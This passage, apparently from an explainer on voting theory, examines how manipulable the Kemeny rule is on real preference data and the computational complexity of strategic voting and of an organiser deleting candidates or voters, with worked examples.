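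In both collections, the Kemeny rule was manipulable about as often as the other rules with the same threshold. One of these rules is Baldwin's, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. Another is Dodgson's, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner. Like the Kemeny rule, these rules add up a candidate's results over several duels, although they look quite different from it.

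The set-safe test also worked well on real preferences. The share of elections in which a group could change the Kemeny winner was close to the share without a set-safe Condorcet winner. So although a leader who fails the test is sometimes safe, as in the election with eleven voters, this seems uncommon.

If, for every pair of rivals, more than half the voters prefer the leader to both, no group can change the result under the Kemeny rule or any other rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. Such a leader exists in 41% of the FairVote elections but only 7% of the Netflix sets, so groups could change the Kemeny winner in at most 59% of the elections and 93% of the sets.

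The FairVote rates are lower for every rule, partly because real elections more often have a dominant candidate. One candidate is first on more than half the ballots in 37% of the FairVote elections, compared with 5% of the Netflix sets.

Despite this difference, the rules ranked in largely the same order in both collections, and the order matched their thresholds. The main exceptions were Bucklin's rule, which compares candidates' median places, and some rules based on last places. These results support the explanation of why Kemeny does worse than maximin when there are four or more candidates. They are weaker evidence of how often groups would bury a leader, because the film viewers had no election to win and the American voters were using instant-runoff voting, which gives little reward for burying. Some of these voters might have voted differently under the Kemeny rule.

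### Working out how to vote

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra found that how hard it is for a group of voters to work out how to change one depends on what the group wants.

If a group wants a particular ranking X to win, its members should all vote X, because no other ballot gives X more support against any rival ranking. For the same reason, a single voter can never obtain their own ranking by lying.

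The members therefore know to vote X without doing any computation, since no other vote will work if that one doesn't. They may not know whether they will succeed, because checking whether X is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete.

This is unusual. Under the Borda rule, for example, a voter who wants a particular ranking sometimes has to submit a different one. Suppose two voters submit abcd, two submit bacd and one submits bcad. A sixth voter wants the result to be abcd. If the sixth voter submits abcd, b finishes ahead of a by 15 points to 14. If the sixth voter submits acdb instead, a has 14 points, b has 13, c has 8 and d has 1, so the result is abcd. Deciding whether a group can submit ballots that produce the ranking it wants is NP-complete under the Borda rule.

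Under the Kemeny rule, it is harder for a group to know how to vote if it cares only about who wins. Its members can still all submit the same ballot, because any ranking they can bring about would also result if they all voted for it. But they have to choose among all the rankings that put their candidate first. In the 19-voter election, six rankings put b first. The group's honest ranking, bacd, fails to elect b, but bcda succeeds. With ten candidates, the group would have 362,880 rankings to choose from.

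The group must find a ballot for which no ranking with another winner has a smaller total distance. Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP and is probably larger than either. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conjecture that securing a Kemeny winner is complete for this class, which would make it one of the hardest problems in it.

The evidence comes from Slater's rule, a close relative of the Kemeny rule that minimises the number of majorities overruled and ignores their margins. Manipulating a version of Slater's rule in which some candidates have more weight than others is provably Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even when only one voter manipulates. In the proof, the other voters have already decided most duels by margins too large for the last voter to reverse. The last voter's choices in the few tied duels represent the true or false values in a logic problem.

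The proof doesn't carry over to the Kemeny rule because each vote changes the margin of every pairwise contest, even one whose winner is certain, so it is hard to limit the last voter's influence to a few chosen pairs.

Related evidence comes from judgment aggregation, in which a group answers several logically connected yes-or-no questions. In *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure in Judgment Aggregation*, de Haan (2016) proved that manipulation under the corresponding Kemeny procedure is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as are bribing members and adding or deleting questions. Rankings are a special case, with one question for each pair of candidates, and may be easier to manipulate than the general problem.

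### Changing who runs and who votes

An organiser may be able to influence the result without voting, for example by disqualifying a candidate. In the nine-vote election, removing c reverses the order of a and b.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra study an organiser who has a preferred order of all the candidates and may delete up to a certain number of them so that the rest are ranked in that order. They prove that deciding whether this is possible is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They acknowledge that the problem is somewhat artificial, since an organiser seldom cares about the exact order of everyone left. They also report that most problems of this kind are equally hard when the organiser only wants a particular candidate to win.

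An organiser who deletes voters can fail by removing whoever disagrees most with the preferred ranking. Suppose three voters submit abc, one submits acb and one submits cba, and the organiser wants acb and may remove one voter. The voter with cba is furthest from acb but shares the organiser's preference for c over b, the only close comparison. Removing that voter leaves b ahead of c by 3 to 1. Removing one of the voters with abc instead ties b and c, so acb becomes one of the two Kemeny rankings and wins if the tie-break is favourable. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conjecture that the problem of deleting voters is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

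### Why hardness gives little protection

These results, like the hardness of finding a Kemeny ranking, describe only the worst case. Walsh (2011), in *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?*, cites theoretical results suggesting that manipulation may often be easy in practice.

Manipulating the Borda rule is NP-hard in general, but in the FairVote and Netflix data, a simple lie worked whenever a group could change the Borda winner at all. Each member of the group moves the favoured candidate to the top and the leader to the bottom, and leaves the rest in their true order.

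Durand's proof supports the same conclusion for the Kemeny rule. When θ is below the threshold and the electorate is large, the voters who prefer b to a almost always succeed if they all put b first and a last, with the others in the order of the shared ranking. They don't need to search for a ballot that works, and a campaign could easily tell its supporters how to vote.

Hardness results also describe how the difficulty grows with the number of candidates, and many elections have only a few. An organiser who may delete up to five of 20 candidates has 21,700 options, which a computer can try in about six hours if it takes a second to find each Kemeny ranking. Adding candidates makes this search harder, but it also makes it harder for the election office to compute the result even when nobody manipulates the election. A group of voters that can run the same software as the office can at least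 test the ballots it is considering.

The group cannot compute how everyone else will vote. In the 19-voter election, the six need to know that a's margin over b is small enough to overcome, that b will beat c and d, and that the other voters won't change their votes in response. They also need to stick together, because if one of the six votes honestly, a wins.
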